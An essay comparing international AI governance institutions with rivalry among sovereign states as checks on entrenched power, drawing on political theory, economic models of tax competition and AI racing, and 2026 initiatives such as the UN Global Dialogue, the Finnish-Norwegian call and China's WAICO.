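# Whether international AI institutions entrench power more than competition among sovereign states does

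## The arrangements being compared

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states to make common rules for a technology that companies in a handful of countries develop and people in nearly every country use. Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some governments and researchers want an international AI authority because they doubt that any one state will hold back while its rivals press ahead. An authority is a body that several states create and give power to make, verify or enforce rules, unlike a forum, where delegates only discuss or report. Critics worry more about the authority than about the race between states. They think one state or company could take over a global regulator and keep control of it, whereas competing independent states restrain both AI companies and governments.

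There are at least four possible arrangements. States could remain rivals, each making its own domestic AI rules. They could set up a common authority over all developers. A coalition of democracies could run a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. Or many authorities could divide the work of governing AI, with no single body above them.

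### Entrenchment, capture, competition and exit

An actor entrenches its power when the others under its control can no longer remove or effectively contest that control. Suppose the president of a sports club changes the rules so that only members the president has appointed can vote at the annual meeting. The president runs the club much as before, but the other members can no longer get rid of a bad president. An actor can also have great power without entrenching it. A supermarket with most of a town's trade has a good deal of power over its customers, but they can still shop elsewhere.

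Capture occurs when one state, company or group takes control of a public body and uses it for its own ends. If the owners of a town's existing taxi firms fill the board that issues taxi licences, and the board then turns away every new driver, they have captured it. International bodies have been captured too. Capture need not last, since a town council, for example, can dismiss the taxi board. It leads to entrenchment when the captor also gains control of the means of dismissal. An institution's founders can also entrench power without any capture, openly and by agreement, when they set it up. The UN Charter gives the five permanent members of the Security Council vetoes, and nobody can amend the Charter without the consent of all five.

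Jurisdictional competition is rivalry between independent governments for people, firms, capital and influence, including through their laws. Two neighbouring towns compete this way when they each cut local business taxes to attract the same warehouse. Exit means leaving a jurisdiction, or moving money, work or data out of it, in response to how it governs, as when a family moves to the next town for a better school. Competition over laws depends on exit, since neither town would have a reason to cut taxes for the warehouse if it could not move, but the threat of exit is often enough without anyone moving.

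Leaving a country is harder for a family with a mortgage and elderly parents nearby than for a firm with a rented office. An AI company can send its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across a border in hours, but it cannot move a finished data centre.

### A ladder of institutional powers

International institutions vary widely in power, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people picturing different ones. Five types matter here, and they can be roughly ranked by how much power they have.

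Forums and scientific panels are the weakest of these institutions. Delegates meet and experts assess the evidence, but governments can ignore both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best-known example. Someone who controlled such a body could influence its agenda and wording. They could keep a danger off the agenda for years, or present a contested finding as a consensus. But other scientists could quickly publish a rival report.

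A standards and testing body decides what counts as a dangerous capability, how to test for it and what result is good enough. Its standards are usually voluntary, but governments copy them into law and large customers write them into contracts. A developer that captured the body could design the tests around its own products, so that competitors would spend months adapting theirs. Because evaluators have to examine models before release, it would also see other developers' work early and learn where their models are weak.

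Verification means checking that states or companies keep to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material by visiting sites and auditing stocks, and an AI equivalent might monitor chips and data centres. Such an agency does not set the limits or punish breaches. Whoever captured it would learn where every rival's computing power is, and could leave their own violations out of the reports and use the agency's good reputation to make accusations against others more credible.

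Whoever captures a licensing authority, which can forbid anyone to train a model above some threshold without permission, can decide who may compete at all. The captor could approve its own training runs and delay a rival's, and its lead would grow while the rival waited. Few international bodies have such powers. One is the International Seabed Authority, whose member states have agreed that nobody may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters without a contract from it. But a licence requirement works only if it is enforced, so the captor of an AI licensing body would also need the cooperation of member states' courts and police, or of the few firms that supply advanced chips.

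A joint project that builds AI itself is at the top of the ladder. Whoever captured it would hold the system and could use it without anyone else's compliance. If the project were far enough ahead, they would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The usual comparison is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pool money for machines that none of them would build alone. CERN has no say over what other laboratories do. A joint AI project could likewise have no power to stop anyone else's work and still be the most valuable target of the five, so the ladder is not a scale of legal authority.

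States have historically held on to their vetoes more firmly in international bodies that had more power over them. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, early international organisations required unanimity because people believed that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to decide by majority because unanimity was impractical, their authority was narrow, and technical experts accepted losing a vote more readily than diplomats did. If the pattern holds for AI, states will accept majority voting in a testing body long before they accept it in a body that could halt their own companies' training runs. A veto in the more powerful body would protect each state that held one if someone else gained control of the body, but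 it would also let that state block action against itself.

### One regulator, one developer, one world government

Arguments about centralising AI often conflate three arrangements that can exist separately. One regulator may oversee many competing developers, as a national aviation authority oversees competing airlines. One developer may be the only organisation that builds frontier AI, with or without a regulator. One world government would hold general powers over everyone and on every subject, including taxation, policing and armed force. An international AI authority would govern only AI and, like the IAEA, could not tax people or command troops.

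The three arrangements are easy to confuse because each could grow into another. A regulator that licensed only one applicant would create a single developer. A single developer with a decisive strategic advantage could do much of what a world government could do, without a constitution or an election. An authority that had to enforce its rules against an unwilling nuclear power would need force, or allies willing to use it, and the comparison with aviation would no longer hold. These claims about how institutions change under pressure need their own evidence, because showing that a world government would be dangerous does not show that a testing body would become one.

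### Rivalry over laws, technology and arms

"Competition" also covers different kinds of rivalry. States compete over laws and investment, over technology, and over military power, and the restraint that rivalry is supposed to provide works differently in each case.

Nearly every state can compete over laws and investment, and small ones often do well. Ireland, for example, attracted large technology firms with a low corporate tax rate. A government that treats residents or businesses badly loses some of them, along with the revenue they bring. Companies can also use regulatory arbitrage, placing an activity under whichever jurisdiction's rules suit them best. The pressure that restrains greedy governments can therefore also weaken careful regulation.

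Far fewer states compete at the front of the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Any restraint here comes from a country's ability to turn to another supplier if it dislikes its current supplier's terms. Because there are only two suppliers of any size, a country has much less choice than a company choosing among nearly two hundred legal systems. Technological rivalry also rewards haste, which is the main complaint of those who want common rules.

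Military rivalry restrains governments through deterrence, which protects states from one another but does not necessarily protect people from their own state. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, to stop its citizens from leaving. Leaving the Eastern bloc was close to impossible despite its intense rivalry with the West. Evidence that tax competition holds down tax rates is therefore weak evidence about what rivalry between AI powers would do for the people who live under them.

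### Where things stood in late 2026

In late 2026, no worldwide body had the power to stop anyone from training an AI model or to inspect a data centre without its owner's consent. Binding rules came from national governments and from the European Union, whose AI Act covers companies that sell in its market. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

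The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. This international treaty is legally binding on those who ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU as having ratified it on 15 May 2026, and Canada and Japan as having signed without ratifying. Its parties accept duties about how they govern AI, but they did not create a regulator that could license or halt a developer.

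**The UN Dialogue and scientific panel.** The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025, and both belong on the lowest rung. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states had a seat alongside companies, academics and civil society groups, which Tanner and colleagues say was a first for an international AI forum. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The US government rejects global governance of AI but took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

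The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel argues that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Bengio and Ressa nevertheless declined to recommend any policy, saying this would politicise the panel's work. The panel has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it.

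**The call led by Finland and Norway.** On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders asked for a stronger arrangement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, along with the president of the European Commission. It stayed open for others to join, and four days later the number of countries had reached 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among them.

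The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would combine the standards body with at least part of the verification agency. The proposal does not include licensing, and none of the signatories proposes a joint project. The call is not binding, even on those who signed it.

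Further pledges followed on 9 November in Paris, where governments, researchers and large AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

**China's organisation.** The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these initiatives that would be a new intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai, its future seat, on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in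 China, names 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa. The United States, India, Japan and the members of the EU are not on the list.

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China's, in early November 2026, was the first. It will then bind its members, but mostly in how they run the organisation. Magliveras sets out the terms article by article. A Council of member states takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must seek consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions, which do not include inspection or licensing, are to match countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, build capacity, support joint research and open-source software, and align members' strategies,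 governance rules and technical standards.

Magliveras thinks the organisation, which has yet to begin work, could still produce binding principles and guidelines that UN negotiators would then find hard to ignore. A member that disliked such a rule could leave at a year's notice. Standards are the likelier source of influence. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capability of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards together or simply adopt Chinese ones. Donors might also gain influence, because corporations and individuals may contribute to the budget if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes.

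Some governments have backed more than one of these arrangements. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call. In June 2026 Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership through which the United States seeks to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI.

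## The case for rivalry between independent states

Kazakhstan could join both Chinese and American initiatives because two separate powers had AI technology to offer. Defenders of rivalry between states want citizens and companies, as well as governments, to have that kind of choice. They expect many governments to be greedy or worse, and they argue that a bad government does less harm and falls sooner if it has neighbours it does not control.

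The argument is much older than AI and relies on four mechanisms. People and capital can leave a badly governed country. Those who stay can compare their government with others. Dissidents and banned ideas can find refuge abroad. And other states can resist an aggressor by force. Each mechanism needs different conditions, so evidence that one works may be only weak evidence about the rest.

### People and capital can leave

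The economist Charles Tiebout gave the argument about exit its standard form in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had shown that governments cannot learn from a market how much to supply of the services people enjoy in common, such as police protection. A rational person understates how much they want the service and hopes to enjoy it while others pay. Tiebout accepted this for national governments but not for local ones. A family that wants good schools can move to a suburb that spends heavily on them, and a golfer can choose a town with a municipal course. Their choice of town reveals what they want, much as a purchase does. Councils need not try to please anyone, because people will move to the towns whose taxes and services suit them.

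The model rests on seven assumptions. People can move freely and know what each town offers. There are many towns. Nobody has to live near a job (Tiebout imagines everyone lives on dividends). No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Each town has a best size, because some resource, such as beachfront, is fixed. Towns below that size try to attract newcomers, while towns above it do the opposite.

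Tiebout was writing about municipalities and thought the argument applied "with less force" to American states. It must apply with even less force to countries, which have border controls and different languages. For AI, the hardest assumption to keep is that bad policy in one place doesn't harm its neighbours. That holds for a badly run town beach, but if a country lets a company release a model that helps people make a pathogen, it endangers everyone, including those who moved away to avoid the risk.

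Brennan and Buchanan's *The Power to Tax* (1980) is more pessimistic about government than Tiebout was. It assumes that a government will raise as much revenue as it can, whatever voters would prefer. Being able to leave then gives people a defence against their government.

Suppose two identical countries each have $100 billion of taxable income and a government that cares only about revenue. Each percentage point of tax reduces that income by $1 billion because people work and invest less. If no income can cross the border, a tax rate of *t* percent leaves a tax base of 100 − *t* billion dollars. Revenue is then *t* × (100 − *t*) / 100 billion dollars, and each government collects the most, $25 billion, at a rate of 50 percent.

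Now suppose income can move between two countries, and $2 billion moves to the country with the lower tax rate for every percentage point of difference. Both governments start at 50 percent, and one cuts its rate to 40. Its tax base grows from $50 billion to $80 billion, because people at home earn $10 billion more and another $20 billion moves in from the neighbour. Its revenue rises to $32 billion while the neighbour's falls to $15 billion, so the neighbour cuts its rate too. Both governments stop cutting at 25 percent, where either would lose money by changing its rate alone. In general, if *m* billion dollars move for each point of difference, both governments settle on a rate of 100 / (2 + *m*) percent.

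| Income that moves per point of difference | Tax rate in both countries | Revenue from each country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $25 billion |
| $2 billion | 25% | $18.75 billion |
| $8 billion | 10% | $9 billion |
| Any amount, after the countries merge | 50% | $25 billion |

The merger in the last row completely undoes the effect of mobility. A government that rules both territories loses nothing when income moves between them, so it goes back to taxing at 50 percent. Two separate governments could get the same result by agreeing on a common rate, which in this view makes tax harmonisation similar to price-fixing between firms.

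The example makes competition look good only because the government in it is greedy. If it would have spent the money on hospitals its residents wanted, a fall from 50 percent to 10 would hurt them. The same arithmetic applies to a safety rule that costs developers money, which is why critics of rivalry fear a race to weaker rules.

Brennan and Buchanan did not recommend a world of wholly separate states either. The chapter on open economies in *The Power to Tax* starts with a small independent country whose citizens can trade abroad but not leave, then adds migration, and ends with federalism. Under federalism, a constitution splits the power to tax among smaller units inside a larger jurisdiction, and people and goods move freely between the units. Someone therefore has to keep the internal borders open. Sovereign states can close theirs, as East Germany did. The theory's case for a limited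 common authority that protects exit is at least as strong as its case for no common authority.

### Citizens can compare, and dissidents can find refuge

A government can face pressure from abroad even when few people can leave the country. David Hume argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that learning did best among "neighbouring and independent states" with close ties of trade and politics. He gave some credit to emulation between them, but more to the limits that small territories put on power and intellectual authority.

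Hume argued that people in a large state get used to tyranny gradually, because its ruler can oppress one distant province at a time without the majority noticing. Even if every province is discontented, people in each are afraid to rebel first because they don't know what the others will do. In a small state, everyone hears of an injustice at once, and people see too much of their ruler to feel much reverence for him. This part of the essay is about the size of states more than competition between them. The argument offers little reassurance about AI, since the two states that lead in it are among the largest in the world.

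Hume argued that rivalry between nations keeps intellectual authority in check. The French were strongly attached to Descartes's philosophy, and other nations found its weak points. Newton's severest critics were also foreigners. Hume contrasted this with China, which he knew only at second hand, where the teaching of Confucius spread through one empire with one language and nobody dared to dispute it. Testing AI models would benefit from similar rivalry. Evaluators in a rival country have good reason to look for faults that a model's home government would prefer not to find, and two or three rivals may be enough to provide this scrutiny.

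Refuge also requires few countries. One willing host can keep an idea alive, whereas a large share of a country's people or capital must be able to leave before the threat of lost revenue disciplines its government. After the Inquisition had condemned Galileo, a printer in Leiden published his last great book in 1638. John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and returned to England after James II was overthrown. Today, people whose government censors domestic chatbots can sometimes download a foreign model and run it themselves. But a country that shelters banned models may also shelter some that other governments had good reason to ban.

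### Other states can resist by force

In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant admitted that independent neighbouring states live in a state of war, but thought this better than merging them under one superior power. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He noted that every ruler would nevertheless prefer to secure peace by ruling the whole world. Kant wanted peace to rest on a balance between powers in lively competition, rather than on a despot weakening everyone.

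Kant objected to a single world monarchy, but he allowed for a "federative union" that prevents hostilities, and elsewhere in *Perpetual Peace* he called for a federation of free states. An agency that inspects data centres on behalf of independent governments looks more like that federation than like a world monarchy.

Armed resistance is the most drastic of the four mechanisms and by far the most destructive. Foreign armies removed the Nazi government after opposition inside Germany had failed to, and tens of millions of people died in that war. Nuclear weapons have since made armed resistance nearly unusable against a great power. Still, if a single world government commanded all the armies, there would be no outside army to resist it.

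### Caplan on why a world tyranny could last

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan combined these mechanisms into an argument about the worst case. Caplan asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last longer. Such governments try to remake how people behave through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Ordinary dictatorships have been much more durable. Caplan thinks contact with other countries only mildly demoralises these dictatorships, because many give their people a reasonable standard of living.

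Caplan argues that the weak point of totalitarian systems was succession, and that they did not end because they worked badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but later leaders, Khrushchev and Gorbachev in Moscow and Deng Xiaoping in Beijing, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

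Caplan's main explanation for this change of heart is that freer countries existed alongside the totalitarian ones and were obviously richer and happier. Senior party officials were the most likely to see them first-hand. A regime can keep its future leaders from making this comparison by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then can't borrow ideas from abroad, so it falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

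The future leaders of a totalitarian world state would have no better-run country to compare with their own. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make its rule more secure, because a ruling party can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than it can work out which changes threaten its power.

Rivalry between states protects against lasting tyranny only if at least one country is freer than the rest, because people elsewhere can compare it with their own. The three totalitarian superstates in Orwell's *1984* fight one another for ever, but Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the tyrannies of the last century, because every country would be equally miserable. Having more independent countries makes it more likely that one of them will liberalise.

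Caplan expects that any world government would start out democratic. It might grow out of regional unions such as the EU, or out of an agency that governments set up to deal with a common danger. An environmental agency strong enough to do its job, for example, would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from global tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and that no free country would then exist outside it.

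Caplan also estimates the danger, though he admits that his numbers involve guesswork. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government appears in the next thousand years and lasts for another thousand at 5 percent. That chance is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change the overall figure to 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use it, and to 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. A ruling party could use such screening to keep likely sceptics out of its leadership. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan called a world totalitarian order "probably more likely than most people think".

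The estimate if the number of countries does not fall and the estimate if only one country remains differ by a factor of 250. These estimates are relevant to an international AI authority only if it later grows into a government, because an agency that tests models or counts chips does not change the number of countries. The chapter's main evidence that such growth happens is the European Union, which its members joined voluntarily and which the United Kingdom has since left.

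Two other parts of the argument look weaker than they did in 2008. Caplan expected isolated regimes to last only a few generations, and North Korea's ruling family is now in its third. The country is very poor and far behind South Korea, but removing its government would be risky because it has nuclear weapons.

The more important doubt concerns AI. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan found it highly implausible that anyone could monopolize such a breakthrough for long enough. If he is wrong, and the leader in AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage, rivalry could itself produce the world state he fears, without going through a democratic stage first.

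Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. But he urges caution about claims of doom, because totalitarian movements have always justified themselves by pointing to some intolerable danger. How much weight his argument deserves in AI policy therefore depends partly on how dangerous one thinks uncontrolled AI development is, and his historical evidence cannot settle that question.

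### China, Europe and the price of division

The usual historical evidence for rivalry is Europe after the fall of Rome, contrasted with imperial China. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report that a single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 by 1300. The three economists ask why the two regions developed so differently and what disadvantages each faced as a result.

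Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Each ruler chooses where on the line to put a capital and how much to spend on an army, whose strength fades with distance. A ruler who leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution. A severe threat of invasion from one end favours an empire, because an empire can spend the whole continent's taxes on a single frontier, whereas a small state next to that frontier would go bankrupt. Threats from both ends favour several states, because an empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one capital. China's main danger came from the nomads of the northern steppe. Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Arab armies on different sides.

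To test this, Ko and colleagues used records of nomadic attacks on China over about 2,000 years. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a long-run probability of political unification that was 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points higher. China averaged 2.5 attacks per decade. They could not repeat the test for Europe because counts of its states exist only by century, so they relied on narrative history there.

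In the model, competing states arm against each other even when no outsider threatens them, whereas an empire would then need no army. Division is therefore wasteful without an outside threat, but it protects at least as much of the population when invaders arrive. The historical record broadly fits the model. Wars between states were more common in Europe than in China, but by very rough estimates, only two European wars before 1750 killed more than five million people, compared with five in China, where a war could bring down the entire empire. China's population fell by about a third, or 30 million people, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. Europe's population grew more steadily, and its only continent-wide collapse after the fall of Rome came during the Black Death.

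In 1750, European states took an average of 58 grams of silver per person in tax, or 27 percent of what a person needed for bare subsistence. China took 11.8 grams, or 6 percent. Brennan and Buchanan's mechanism, in which rivalry restrains greedy rulers, would suggest the opposite. But European rulers competed mainly with armies, which they had to pay for, and most of their subjects could not easily leave. The Dutch Republic sheltered dissidents such as Locke but still took 189 grams per person, the highest figure Ko and colleagues give for any country.

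The study gives good evidence that a divided system recovers better from disasters. It does not measure political liberty, so it cannot show that division made Europeans freer. Its results may also apply less well today. Several states cope better than an empire with threats from both sides only if military strength fades quickly with distance, as it did when armies marched with porters and horses. Missiles and cyberattacks lose much less of their force over distance.

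### The argument applied to AI

Opponents of global AI governance tend to combine two arguments. The liberty argument is that people everywhere are safer if no single body controls a technology this powerful. The national advantage argument is that a country that leads in AI should not let others slow it down. To separate the two, one can ask whether an opponent would hold the same view if a rival country were ahead.

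In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes one argument about liberty and another about feasibility and national security. Thierer worries about the surveillance that worldwide control of computing would require. Thierer also argues that bans and pauses are futile, because many countries will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing, and that the United States should make sure it has the same capabilities. A Chinese official could make this second argument just as well. Thierer favours constant communication between governments, informal norms and professional standards over a global regulator.

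Some people who want stronger controls on AI share the worry about concentrated power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments might regulate AI through the chips it runs on. Regulators can detect large clusters of chips, measure their computing power and deny chips to particular users, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The paper explores options such as an international chip registry and a requirement that several parties approve risky training runs. But it lists the centralisation of power among the main risks, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls periodically.

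Brennan and Buchanan's argument bears most directly on AI when an authority can deny someone chips. If one country wrongly refuses a developer access to chips, the developer can try another. If a single body controlled access everywhere, moving would be useless, as it is in the tax example after the two countries merge. A registry that only recorded who owned which chips would not have this effect.

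In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Senior State Department officials repeated this position in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led supply partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau as wanting to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and in China's WAICO.

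Landau did appeal to liberty, crediting American strength to "the freedom of free people" and a dynamic private sector. But Landau's conclusion was about winning: "no state-directed rival can keep pace" if the United States and like-minded countries unleash their companies. Hume and Caplan would have little reason to welcome that outcome for its own sake, because their argument depends on rivals that keep competing, and it applies to an American monopoly as much as to a Chinese one.

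Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, criticised governments that try to build and control every layer of AI technology within their own borders, according to IANS. Helberg proposed to the partner countries that they replace this "digital sovereignty" with "innovation sovereignty", in which trusted partners specialise, collaborate and compete at the technological frontier. More than 20 countries backed the initiative, Landau said. The economic case for specialising is strong, since few countries could afford to build everything themselves. But a country that gives up its own chips or models for efficiency will find it harder to refuse its supplier's terms later, and the case for rivalry relies on countries being able to refuse.

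## The case for a common international authority

Most governments have no frontier AI of their own, so they already have to accept their supplier's terms and have no say in how carefully American or Chinese companies build the next model. Supporters of a common authority think critics should compare it with a world without agreed rules, where whichever state or company is ahead decides for everyone. An authority in which many states had a voice, they argue, would spread power more widely.

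### When the leader makes the rules

Suppose an American company wants to release a model that could help criminals break into banks, and the US government allows it. The criminals can attack banks in Kenya as easily as banks in Ohio, but Kenyans cannot vote in American elections. If both countries belonged to an authority that set testing standards, Kenya could at least have a vote on how safe the model had to be.

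In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) describe a binding international agreement as an exchange in which a state gives up some freedom over its own policies and gains influence over foreign policies that affect its citizens. They consider the power to make such bargains one of the most important parts of sovereignty, so a state that refuses on principle to use it limits its own citizens' choices.

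Weak states gain more from the exchange if AI makes strong states much stronger. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If that comparison is even roughly right, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage without needing to capture any institution. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about companies as well as governments, and cites the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

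Whoever leads in AI could dominate the others only if the lead were large and lasting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short may not let anyone dominate, unless AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it.

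An authority also disperses power only if weaker states have some real influence in it. Replying to Keohane and colleagues in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) argue that powerful states create international bodies for their own benefit and mean them to affect weaker countries most. Keohane and colleagues accept that rich countries coerced poorer ones when they set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), but report that many rulings by its Appellate Body required powerful members such as the United States and the EU to withdraw or revise their own trade measures. A weak state may therefore gain something even from rules that strong states wrote, but that gain was not secure. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

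### Why a race rewards haste

The second argument is that developers racing one another may each take safety risks that all of them would rather avoid. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

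Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same level of precautions, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *es*ε/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely, and this possibility gives it an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing precautions when the gain equals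 the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
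|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. Surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and when all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions if it can see another close behind.

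Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a great deal (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5. The risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble in this case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the model shows how common rules could help developers who all want to avoid a disaster. If an authority could enforce a minimum of *s* = 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 percent, regardless of how many teams competed or how much they disliked each other.

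In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, which complicates the case for inspections. But they also note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Inspectors could address both concerns by reporting whether a developer is keeping to the limits without revealing how capable its models are.

The model also supports merging teams, which critics of concentrated power would dislike. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging is usually the best way to reduce the number of teams, and a complete merger would end the race. But the model measures only the chance of a disaster. It leaves out what the winner later does with a safe and very powerful AI, so it cannot show that one merged team would be better than several teams under common safety rules.

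### International rules and democracy at home

Keohane and colleagues add a third argument, about power inside countries. They think international institutions can restrain special interests, protect minorities and improve public debate, although critics often say that such remote bodies weaken democracy. They argue that democracies already keep courts and central banks at a distance from voters for the same reasons.

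The argument's main example of a special interest is the tariff lobby. A protected industry gains a lot from a tariff, while millions of consumers each lose a little and rarely organise. Members of the US Congress traded favours for such industries until tariffs reached a record high in 1930. In 1934, a law let the president, who answered to the whole country, cut American tariffs in return for cuts abroad. This gave exporters a reason to lobby against protection at home. The WTO and its predecessor later extended this system to many countries.

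AI companies resemble those protected industries in some ways. A few well-organised firms could gain enormously, while the risks are spread over a public that is hard to organise. If a safety test were part of a treaty, a company that wanted its own government to drop the test would have to overcome opposition from other governments too.

Gartzke and Naoi object that the 1934 law was a domestic measure for making deals with one country at a time, and that it was meant to help exporters and benefited consumers as a by-product. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik reply in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011) that exporters can pursue their own profits and still serve the general interest. That is a fair reply about trade, but it doesn't answer the objection that the law was a domestic measure for bilateral deals, so the 1934 case is better evidence for reciprocal agreements than for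 a standing international authority.

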